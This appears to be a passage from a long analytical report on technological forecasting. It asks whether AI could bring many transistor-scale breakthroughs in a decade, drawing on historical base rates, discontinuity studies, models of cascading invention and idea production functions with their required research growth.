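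These figures are less precise than they look, because the base rate is uncertain. Seven arrivals in one century could plausibly come from an underlying rate of three to 14 per century, so the chance of three or more in a normal decade could be anywhere from 0.3% to 18%. This range allows only for chance, not for disagreement about what belongs on the list. With the merged count of three a century, the chance is 0.4%, and with one a century it is about 0.02%. In *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, Carlaw and Lipsey simulate an economy in which a new general purpose technology arrives every 35 years on average, which is less than half the rate in their own list for the 20th century.

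The Poisson model also leaves out several things that matter here:

- **The rate may change.** The number of researchers grew throughout the 20th century, and the historical list suggests that the rate has risen over the long run. Part of any future rise might have happened without AI.
- **Arrivals may not be independent.** One breakthrough may help to bring about another, which the next section examines. A war or a surge in research funding can also produce several at once. Either would make clusters more common than the model predicts.
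- **Technologies don't arrive on a particular date.** Carlaw and Lipsey chose their model's settings so that 90% of a technology's spread takes 130 years. Moving a date from invention to first wide use can put a technology in a different decade.
- **People notice clusters after the fact.** The 3% applies to a decade chosen in advance. At the normal pace, the chance that at least one decade in a century contains three or more is about 29%.

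The last of these is a reason to fix the decade now, as the test for the many-breakthroughs claim does.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

One can look for sudden jumps in measured performance instead of judging which inventions were important. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the temperatures at which superconductors work. The researchers collected suggestions for inventions that might have caused a jump, then looked for relevant measures with enough historical data.

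They measured each jump in years of normal progress. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend rather than reflecting noisy data.

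They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14, because one event can show up in several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
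- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War that could fire a shell 25 miles into the air
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957
- a superconductor, discovered in 1987, that works at over 90 degrees above absolute zero

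About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat this as a rough upper limit for technology in general. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big jump at some point, and guessed that about a third of those, or 8% of technologies, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. His sample is fairer, but he relied on quick reading and his own judgment instead of measured data.

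Neither study counts transistor-scale breakthroughs, because a sudden advance need not be an important one. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Counting sudden advances can also miss important inventions. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in recorded American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Printing caused no robust jump in the number of books, although the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

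The results also depend heavily on what one measures and which trend one expects to continue. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. But warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all large ships, had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Nuclear weapons represent about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight but were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The first Atlantic cable was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

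Sempere had the same difficulty in *Discontinuous Progress*, a study of the fastest trips around the world. The first human spaceflight, in 1961, was worth either one year or 27.5 years of progress, depending on whether he used the time taken or its logarithm. In the discussion of his later article on the 50 technologies, he defended treating the MOS transistor as a jump, arguing that it could be made much smaller than earlier transistors. But Nordhaus's figures for the cost of computing show no jump at that time.

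A jump in a measure is informative if people chose that measure beforehand because it affects what they can do. In 1957, for instance, the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, regardless of how the cost of rockets changed. A commenter in the same discussion argued that the distinction between sudden and gradual change is almost useless, because anyone who examines enough variables can find a smooth one. That goes too far, but it does show why people should choose the measure before they see the result.

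Of Grace's 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore signal faster progress to come in the same field, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. But jumps do not seem to have become more frequent since 1800. Of the nine robust jumps since 1900, including those worth less than a century of progress, seven had happened by 1960. If breakthroughs had been speeding up technology as a whole, one might have expected more jumps after 1960.

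### A few large insights or many small improvements?

Whether AI can raise the base rate depends partly on what usually limits progress. A small number of very capable AI systems might make a great difference if progress depends on a few exceptional ideas. But if it comes from thousands of modest improvements, AI would have to do a large share of the world's research and engineering to raise the rate.

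This was one of the main disagreements between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson expected progress to depend on many small insights from many firms, so he doubted that any single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could matter more than everything else combined. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans developed science and industry.

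The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later made a more detailed case for gradual change. He argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, someone will usually have built one that does it fairly well, because even the weaker machine is worth having. He made the idea testable by forecasting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected AI progress to become less prone to sudden jumps as the field grew.

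Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied in that exchange that the history of other technologies reveals little about one that works on a new principle. In 1800, nobody could have estimated the power of an atomic bomb from the history of gunpowder. AI Impacts' data fit his example. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that such cases are rare, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to think that AI is one of them.

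AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend, and for 38% in trends that had at least one. So most progress came in smaller steps, even in trends chosen because they might contain jumps. But these percentages don't count any faster growth that followed a jump as part of its contribution. In semiconductors, for example, the long fall in the cost of computing after 1971 came from improving devices that a few inventions had made possible.

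Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the large-insight view to biology in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argues that most progress in the field comes from a tiny number of discoveries, mainly broad tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that about one arrives each year and that together they may account for more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries might come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and that AI systems could fill that role.

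Amodei's best evidence is that some of these tools could have come much earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a general gene-editing method. He also notes that the same people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

But a shortage of ideas may not fully explain the delay. The MOS transistor came 15 years after Shockley's idea for it because it needed a clean oxide. More good ideas in 1946 might have shortened that wait, but only if some had been about oxides. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the decisive tools and forget the small advances that made them usable.

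Even if Amodei is right, the discoveries he describes are much smaller than transistor-scale breakthroughs. Biotechnology as a whole is one entry on the list of 24, and it has developed over roughly 50 years. At one tool a year, it took about 50 tools to produce one general purpose technology. At ten a year, biology would produce another 50 in five years, or enough for two such technologies per decade. This conversion is very rough, and it assumes that the new tools would lead to new technologies, when many would simply improve biotechnology. But it shows how someone could expect a hundred major discoveries in a decade without expecting five breakthroughs on the scale of the transistor.

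AI's own progress fits neither view neatly. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won the field's main competition by a wide margin, though it had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

People who discussed Sempere's article disagreed about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The largest earlier model, released only a few months before, had 17 billion. GPT-3 looked like a jump in size, but its skill at predicting text was about what researchers expected from the trend in smaller models, so one commenter called it an almost central example of continuous progress. On this view, any jump was in how much OpenAI chose to spend.

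GPT-3 also relied on the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The transformer probably counts as a large insight, but much of its value emerged only after engineers spent years making the models bigger and the training more efficient. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and they have again improved on the first versions through many smaller changes. AI therefore looks more like semiconductors than like nuclear weapons, with an occasional new method followed by a long period of improvement. If other fields work the same way, AI systems that are good only at improving existing methods would make existing technologies advance faster but might add few new ones.

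## Test whether one breakthrough brings on the next

Inventors build on earlier inventions, but the base rate treats breakthroughs as independent events. *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies* (Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli, 2014) gives printing as an example. Gutenberg adapted his movable type from the stamps that jewellers used to mark their products, and his press from the wine press. The steam engine led to railways and iron steamships, and the computer needed electricity.

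Dependence of this kind does not imply acceleration, which depends on how many further breakthroughs each breakthrough leads to. Similarly, everyone has parents, even in a shrinking population, and population growth depends on how many children people have on average.

### Cascades, cycles and insights

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post Yudkowsky wrote in November 2008 during his debate with Hanson, describes three ways in which one advance can bring on others. The first is a cascade, a chain in which one thing leads to a different thing. Farming, for example, kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. It also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. A cascade can look like a sudden jump in the historical record even if the effort behind it never changes.

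A cycle is a process whose output becomes its own input. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each split causes. The reaction grows if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. Fermi calculated that the factor would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. On 2 December, with the 57th in place, the team pulled out the last neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off, but after the final pull, of twelve inches, it kept rising. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, with the radiation doubling every two minutes. The factor was 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the radiation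 would have levelled off again.

At a factor of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 rounds of splitting to double, so each round must have lasted about a tenth of a second. Shorter rounds would have made the radiation double sooner, but at a factor of 0.9994 they would only have made it level off sooner.

Yudkowsky's third category, insight, is knowledge like Newton's calculus that makes a range of problems easier to solve. One insight often leads to another, but insights do not form a cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

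In semiconductors, the steps from the transistor to the microprocessor formed a cascade, because each was a different invention. Shrinking components year after year was more like a cycle, and it produced most of the fall in the cost of computing.

### Why the factor is hard to measure

Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that discoveries, unlike neutrons, are all different and can't be counted in a common unit. That is why economists rarely try to measure how many discoveries it takes to produce another. Because a self-improving AI would have to invent a new improvement each time, he did not expect it to grow as smoothly as Fermi's pile. He still thought it reasonable to ask what the average multiplication factor was.

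Commenters on the post also pointed out that Fermi could use a precise theory to predict which layer would make the difference, whereas Yudkowsky had no such theory of discovery. The example therefore shows how much a tiny change in the factor can matter if the factor is already close to 1, but it provides no evidence that research is near that point.

We can't calculate the factor from a family tree of past breakthroughs. Suppose a historian takes the list of 24 general purpose technologies and assigns each one, except the first, to the earlier technology that contributed most to it. That makes 23 successors for 24 technologies, an average of 0.96. A list of 240 would give 0.996. The average is always just under 1, whether the pace was rising or falling, because every technology after the first counts as exactly one successor.

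A better method would count successors only for technologies old enough to have produced all of theirs, but some successors take centuries to arrive. Historians would also have to divide the credit when an invention drew on several earlier ones, as printing did. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many successors a transistor-scale breakthrough produces on average.

### A worked example

Suppose each breakthrough leads to 0.8 further breakthroughs on average, and each step takes ten years. These numbers are invented. The first breakthrough leads to 0.8 others, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The total, including the first, is

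1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 – 0.8) = 5

With a factor of 1.2, each term is larger than the one before, so the expected total grows without limit.

| Steps after the first breakthrough | Expected total, factor 0.8 | Expected total, factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 225 |

Suppose AI halves the delay between steps to five years. With a factor of 0.8, the expected total after 50 years rises from 3.7 to 4.6. But each breakthrough still leads to only 0.8 others, so the total still ends at five, just sooner. With a factor of 1.2, halving the delay makes a much bigger difference, but that cascade would have kept growing without AI.

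In practice some breakthroughs do not come from a cascade at all. If *b* independent breakthroughs arrive per decade and each leads to *m* others, with *m* below 1, the overall pace settles at

*b* ÷ (1 – *m*)

The base rate of 0.7 per decade could therefore mean 0.7 independent breakthroughs and a factor of zero, or 0.14 independent breakthroughs and a factor of 0.8. The historical count fits both, but the same increase in the factor would speed up breakthroughs far more in the second case. There, raising the factor from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the pace, and raising it to 0.98 would multiply it by ten.

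Even the tenfold increase would be a one-off speed-up, since the pace would eventually settle at seven per decade. That would be enough for the many-breakthroughs claim, which therefore does not need a factor above 1. But the rise would be slow, taking about 34 steps to get halfway, and it would look like an acceleration throughout that time.

The factor is also only an average. If the number of successors follows the Poisson formula used for the base rate, at a factor of 0.8 about 45% of breakthroughs lead to no others, while roughly one in eight starts a cascade of ten or more. At a factor of 1.2, about 69% of cascades still die out. Neither a run of ten linked breakthroughs nor a cascade that stopped early would therefore prove whether the factor had passed 1.

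### A simulation that invents circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested whether inventions can build on one another when nobody plans the sequence. Their inventions were logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into outputs of 0 or 1. A computer can work out exactly what any combination of these circuits does, but it could not do the same for real technologies such as papermaking and fertiliser production.

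Most runs started with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Each run also had a fixed list of just under 90 needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. Every step worked as follows:

1. The program chose between two and 12 components at random, including circuits it had kept from earlier steps, and wired them together at random.
2. It compared the behaviour of each new circuit with the list of needs.
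3. It kept a circuit that came closer to meeting a need than any before it, or that did the same job as an existing circuit at a lower cost in components. The new circuit replaced the old one wherever the old one was in use.
4. The circuit it kept became a component that later steps could use.

A standard run lasted 250,000 steps, which took about 20 hours of computer time according to Arthur's later book, *The Nature of Technology*. The most complex circuits from these runs included a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers, and a circuit that tests whether two such numbers are equal. No single run produced all the circuits of this complexity.

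When Arthur and Polak cut the list to needs that help in building adders, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. The shorter list led to a difficult goal faster but produced a narrower collection of components.

An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and nine outputs, and a circuit with that many inputs and outputs could behave in more than 10<sup>177,554</sup> different ways. The program had practically no chance of finding the right one in a single lucky step. It succeeded because it first built simpler circuits that met simpler needs, and then used them as parts.

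In the most telling experiment, Arthur and Polak deleted one of those simpler needs, the full adder, from the shortened list. A full adder adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. Without it, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps, more than 15 times as many as it had needed to find the 8-bit adder.

If real invention works the same way, faster research alone may not keep a cascade going, because people also need a reason to develop the intermediate inventions. Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and a need for radio communication. The first microprocessor likewise came from an order for calculator chips.

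Little happened in the simulation for long stretches, and then a key circuit appeared and others quickly followed. In one of Arthur's examples, a full adder appeared after 32,000 steps, and adders for two, three and four digits followed fairly soon. New circuits also made old ones obsolete, so the number in use sometimes fell. A few circuits became components of many others, while most had few uses. The average multiplication factor for real inventions could likewise depend on a handful of them, such as the transistor.

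The simulation shows that a cascade can happen without a plan, but not that it can continue forever, because the fixed list of needs would eventually run out. The needs were also unusually orderly, since a large adder, for example, mostly repeats the pattern of a small one. When Arthur and Polak replaced the complicated needs with random functions, the program often failed to meet them. Random functions also worked poorly as intermediate needs.

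Engineers plan their designs rather than wiring parts together at random. Someone who understands binary addition could design an 8-bit adder even if nobody had any use for a full adder on its own. AI systems might similarly solve harder problems by planning through several intermediate inventions that have no use by themselves. This would remove part of the constraint, but only in fields the AI understands well enough to plan that far ahead.

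### A growth model in which knowledge brings the next technology closer

Some economic models, including Carlaw and Lipsey's, assume that general purpose technologies arrive at a constant average rate. Schaefer and colleagues wanted to explain why the gaps between these technologies seem to have shrunk, so they made the rate depend on accumulated knowledge.

In their model, firms pay for research that improves their products, and each improvement adds to a stock of applied knowledge. This knowledge raises *B*, the level of the current general purpose technology, which measures how productive the technology makes research. *B* rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again. The number of new general purpose technologies in any year is random, with an average of 0.0045 × *B*. The expected wait for the next one is therefore about 222 years when *B* is 1, as it is at the start of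 the simulation, and about 22 years when *B* is 10.

In this model, a breakthrough may delay the next one before it helps to bring it about. A new technology can lower *B* when it arrives, because researchers have no experience with it. Economic growth then slows, and the next breakthrough becomes less likely for a while. *B* climbs again as researchers learn to use the technology, and the long-run trend is upwards because some of the older knowledge remains useful.

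Schaefer and colleagues simulated the years from 1809 to 2008 a thousand times. They chose the settings so that an average run would match the historical list, with about 11 arrivals, more in the second century than the first. Individual runs ranged from four arrivals to 24.

The model reproduces the historical pattern, which shows that self-reinforcing progress is compatible with the record. But this is weak evidence that knowledge speeds up the arrival of new technologies, because Schaefer and colleagues assumed that it does and then adjusted the settings until the results fit. A constant rate averaging 11 arrivals in 200 years would also give a wide spread over a thousand runs, from about two to about 23.

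The model also allows only one active general purpose technology at a time. Schaefer and colleagues acknowledge that real ones coexist and often support one another, as electricity and computers do, which might make the true factor higher. They also suggest that a growing number of new technologies could compete for scarce research resources. The factor would then fall as the pace rose, which might limit any acceleration.

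### From finding combinations to testing them

If inventions are combinations of earlier ones, the number of possible inventions grows much faster than the number of existing ones. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this idea. He compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the theory with numbers. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 different pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, they produce 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas can form 6,076 untried pairs, which produce 61 more useful ideas. Going from 49 new ideas to 61 is a multiplication factor of 1.24. In the next step, those 61 lead to about 109, a factor of 1.8. The factor rises because each new idea has more existing ideas to combine with.

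Models that allow combinations of more than two things can grow faster still. *The TAP equation* (2022) analyses several versions of one such model, in which larger combinations are harder to make and some existing items become obsolete at every step. In a related model from *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), the number of items can become infinite in a finite time. No real economy can do that, so something the model leaves out must eventually limit growth.

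Weitzman answered that people run out of capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones. In the essay's example, testing a pair of ideas costs $1 million. If the United States had spent its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on research, it could have tested 21 million pairs in a year. That would be enough for the fifth period, which has about 1.6 million untested pairs, but not for the sixth, which has about 153 million.

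After that, extra combinations make no difference, because there are always more than anyone can test. Each useful idea brings in income that pays for a certain number of tests, and those tests produce a certain number of new ideas, so the economy settles into steady exponential growth instead of exploding. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that this result assumes the share of useful combinations stays constant, at 1% or any other level. If combinations become harder to make work, growth can stop, and if they become easier, it can explode.

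The economist Charles Jones considered how good each new idea is, instead of just counting useful ones. Suppose the quality of combinations follows a bell curve. Someone starting from the mean needs two tries, on average, to find something better. From one standard deviation above the mean, it takes about six tries, and from five, more than three million. In Jones's model, this rising difficulty offsets the rapidly increasing number of combinations, so growth is again steady. But Jones assumes that researchers can sort through the combinations without using time or resources. If examining each one used some of either, progress would slow down.

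AI could help most with the sorting. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) describes two ways it can help. It can find relevant knowledge that researchers would otherwise miss, as a literature search tool does. It can also predict which combinations will work, as when the company Atomwise uses AI to choose molecules that might make good drugs.

Neither removes the problem completely. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe, if combinations can be any size. According to the essay, Agrawal and his co-authors doubt that any AI could keep up forever. But an AI that organised the possibilities well would need to examine only a tiny fraction of them, and it may not reach its limit in the next few decades.

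### When more automation means less ambitious research

AI also changes what inventors have an incentive to try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how distant the fields they combine should be. In the model, combinations of more distant fields succeed less often but bring larger gains when they do. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation replaces its own.

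In this model, AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to be more ambitious. But it also helps their competitors. Combining distant fields opens up more opportunities for later researchers, so a firm that succeeds at it attracts more rivals and loses its monopoly sooner. As AI takes over more research tasks, the threat from rivals can come to outweigh the encouragement to be ambitious.

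In the main simulation, firms choose the most distant combinations when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Beyond that level they choose closer combinations, but knowledge still grows faster because innovations arrive more often. Bazzichi and colleagues also tried settings in which distant combinations bring larger gains and open up more opportunities, and extra research firms hinder one another less. In those settings, firms choose the most distant combinations at about 25% automation, and knowledge grows fastest at about 70%, beyond which more automation slows its growth.

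So automation reduces growth only under some of the assumptions. The model's settings are illustrative, not estimated from data, and growth is steady at any given level of automation, so the model cannot produce a growth rate that keeps rising by itself. Its main contribution is to identify a conflict between private rewards and cascades. A breakthrough that opens up extra opportunities for rivals is more likely to start a cascade, but those opportunities also shorten its inventor's monopoly. Without them, more automation would never make firms in the model less ambitious.

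Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger or longer protection for innovators might encourage bolder research. Public funding could do the same, since universities do not depend on monopoly profits.

The evidence they cite from actual research is mixed. A study of papers published since 1980 found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. Another study found that after AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was introduced, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with other proteins. Neither result measures how many further discoveries each discovery led to.

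Theorists also disagree about how AI's effect on research changes as AI becomes more capable. Bazzichi and colleagues report that the economist Joshua Gans found nearly the reverse of their own pattern, with limited AI favouring small improvements and only very capable AI favouring novel research. If Gans is right, current evidence of narrowing may be a poor guide to the effects of more capable systems.

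### What would raise the factor itself

Suppose a breakthrough suggests 80 follow-up projects, each with a 1% chance of producing another breakthrough. On average, it leads to 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 further breakthroughs. If AI completes the same 80 projects in half the time, the average is still 0.8. It can exceed 1 only if the number of projects or their chance of success increases.

If better prediction by AI helped researchers choose projects with a 1.5% chance of success, the factor would rise to 1.2. Planning the intermediate steps would also help, since some projects fail only because a necessary part does not yet exist.

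Lower costs could increase the number of projects. If the budget that used to pay for 80 projects now paid for 120, the factor would again be 1.2, provided that the extra 40 were equally promising. Researchers usually try the best ideas first, so the gain would probably be smaller. Faster work would raise the factor in this way only if it saved money that the laboratory then spent on trying more ideas.

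Wider access to knowledge could help inventors see uses for a breakthrough outside their own field. New markets for intermediate inventions could also help, as hearing aids gave the early transistor a market. A general method that made many kinds of research cheaper, which Yudkowsky would call an insight, could raise the factor in several fields at once. AI may be such a method, and AI that improves AI could strengthen the effect.

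For the acceleration to last after an initial rise in the factor, the factor has to stay above 1 at every later step, even once researchers have tried the most promising follow-ups and the remaining ones have become harder. If each step reduced the factor by 5%, a factor that started at 1.2 would fall below 1 after four steps.

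## Calculate how much more research would be needed

Harder discoveries take more research. Economists estimate how much more with an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of technological progress from the amount of research under way and the level technology has already reached. A common version is

*g* = θ × *S*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>–β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it as total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *g* is the percentage growth rate of *A*, *S* is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

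The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 32 times as fast, and if λ is 0.5, only 10 times as fast. People who work at the same time can't build on one another's results, and they often pursue the same results. For example, Noyce came up with his integrated circuit about four months after Kilby demonstrated one, so their companies must have duplicated some work.

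The exponent β (beta) allows for diminishing returns. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. When λ is 1, a β of 1 means that each doubling of the technology level doubles the number of researchers needed to maintain that rate, and a β of 3 means that each doubling multiplies the number by eight.

Technology can still grow steadily if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. When effort grows at a rate *n*, technology's growth rate settles at λ*n* ÷ β. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year.

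### How much harder research has become

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They divided the growth rate in a field by the number of people doing research in it, and called the result research productivity. If a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth, this ratio would not change.

Researchers are difficult to count, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working paper that preceded the article, divided research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so a pay rise isn't counted as extra research.

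"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example, treating it as a doubling every two years for almost half a century, which is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, and dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2 for chip density, if λ is 1. Each doubling therefore required only about 14% more researchers than the one before, but over some 21 doublings this compounds to an 18-fold increase.

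They found declines almost everywhere else they looked. The last column of the table converts their rates.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 10 |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | About 5% | 14 |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | About 5% | 14 |
| Publicly traded American firms, on average | About 10% | 7 |
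| Whole American economy | 5.1% | 14 |

The last row, for the whole economy, matters most here. If breakthroughs such as the transistor kept opening up new, easier problems, research productivity could fall in every individual field but not across the economy. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell 41-fold across the economy between the 1930s and the early 21st century, as research effort rose 23-fold and productivity growth slowed somewhat. It recovered slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, but the general purpose technologies of the 20th century did not stop the long decline.

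The economy-wide figure is crude because the spending data cover only the United States and include music, books and films as well as research. Neither flaw could plausibly hide a 41-fold change.

A more serious criticism is that the method Bloom and his co-authors used treats economic growth as a direct measure of new ideas (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*). Growth also depends on regulation, competition and how well ideas spread between firms, so it can slow while ideas arrive as fast as ever.

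Fort and her co-authors therefore examined the two steps separately, using census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021 and patents as their measure of ideas. Patents per dollar of research fell among publicly traded firms but rose among firms as a whole. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose in both groups. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the part of that growth that patents did not explain declined.

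Patents are an imperfect measure, since many ideas are never patented and some patents may matter more than others. The two groups of economists disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Both groups agree that the same percentage growth now takes far more research than it used to. They disagree about the cause, which affects the forecast.

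### The forecast of a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine this function with a projection of AI progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They define a century of progress as the improvement that would follow if research effort kept growing at about its past rate, which they round to 4% a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values they take from Bloom and his co-authors, productivity would rise about 3.5-fold over the hundred years. They then calculate how much research would achieve the same in ten years:

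1. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5<sup>0.75</sup> is 10.
2. Diminishing returns then set in ten times as fast as well, so effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%.
3. Ten years of 40% growth is a 29-fold rise, and 21.5 × 29 is about 620.

This is why they claim that research effort has to rise at least 600-fold. In practice, effort would not jump on the first day, so they also estimated the constant growth rate that would be enough. It is about 100% a year, which compounds to roughly 1,000-fold over the decade.

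The 40% in the second step is slightly too low. Compressing a century into a decade requires the whole century's growth in research effort, and 4% a year compounds to a 50-fold rise over a hundred years, not the 29-fold rise that 40% a year produces over ten. Using 50 raises the required increase from 620-fold to about 1,100-fold. This has little effect on the outcome because a 620-fold rise along the paper's path would still deliver about 91 years of progress.

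On the supply side, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the moment when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the computing power they use to train models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement through a software feedback loop. Models still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run them doubles. Multiplying these gives fivefold growth a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. (A later passage describes the conservative case as ten-billion-fold, which does not match their own table.)

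They estimate that about ten million people now work in research. A 600-fold increase would equal six billion researchers, and a ten-million-fold increase would equal 100 trillion. They calculate that the conservative scenario would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade after AI matched human researchers.

### An independent derivation

We can check the requirement without assuming an initial jump in research effort. In the simplest case, λ is 1. If research effort has always grown by 4% a year, all past research equals 25 years of work at today's level (1 ÷ 0.04). Another century of 4% growth would make the total about 55 times as large, or 1,365 years of work at today's level, so the century would add 1,340 years of work. To fit that into ten years, research effort has to average 134 times today's level. If it starts at today's level and grows by a constant percentage, it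 has to reach about 900 times that level by the end of the ten years.

The general version follows the same steps, with growth compounding continuously:

1. According to the idea production function, *A*<sup>β</sup> is proportional to all the research done so far, with each year's effort counted as *S*<sup>λ</sup>.
2. If effort has grown at rate *n* and now stands at *S*<sub>0</sub>, the research done so far adds up to *S*<sub>0</sub><sup>λ</sup> ÷ (λ*n*).
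3. A normal century would multiply that total by e<sup>100λ*n*</sup>.
4. Ten years of growth at a faster rate *m* would add *S*<sub>0</sub><sup>λ</sup> × (e<sup>10λ*m*</sup> – 1) ÷ (λ*m*).

The decade matches the century if both lead to the same total. Dividing by the research done so far gives

1 + (*n* ÷ *m*) × (e<sup>10λ*m*</sup> – 1) = e<sup>100λ*n*</sup>

The table shows the solutions for *m* when *n* is 4%. The last column shows how much progress ten-million-fold growth in research effort would bring in a decade.

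| λ | Rise in research effort needed over ten years | Growth each year | Years of progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900-fold | × 2.0 | 310 |
| 0.75 | 2,700-fold | × 2.2 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 27,000-fold | × 2.8 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 32-million-fold | × 5.6 | 86 |

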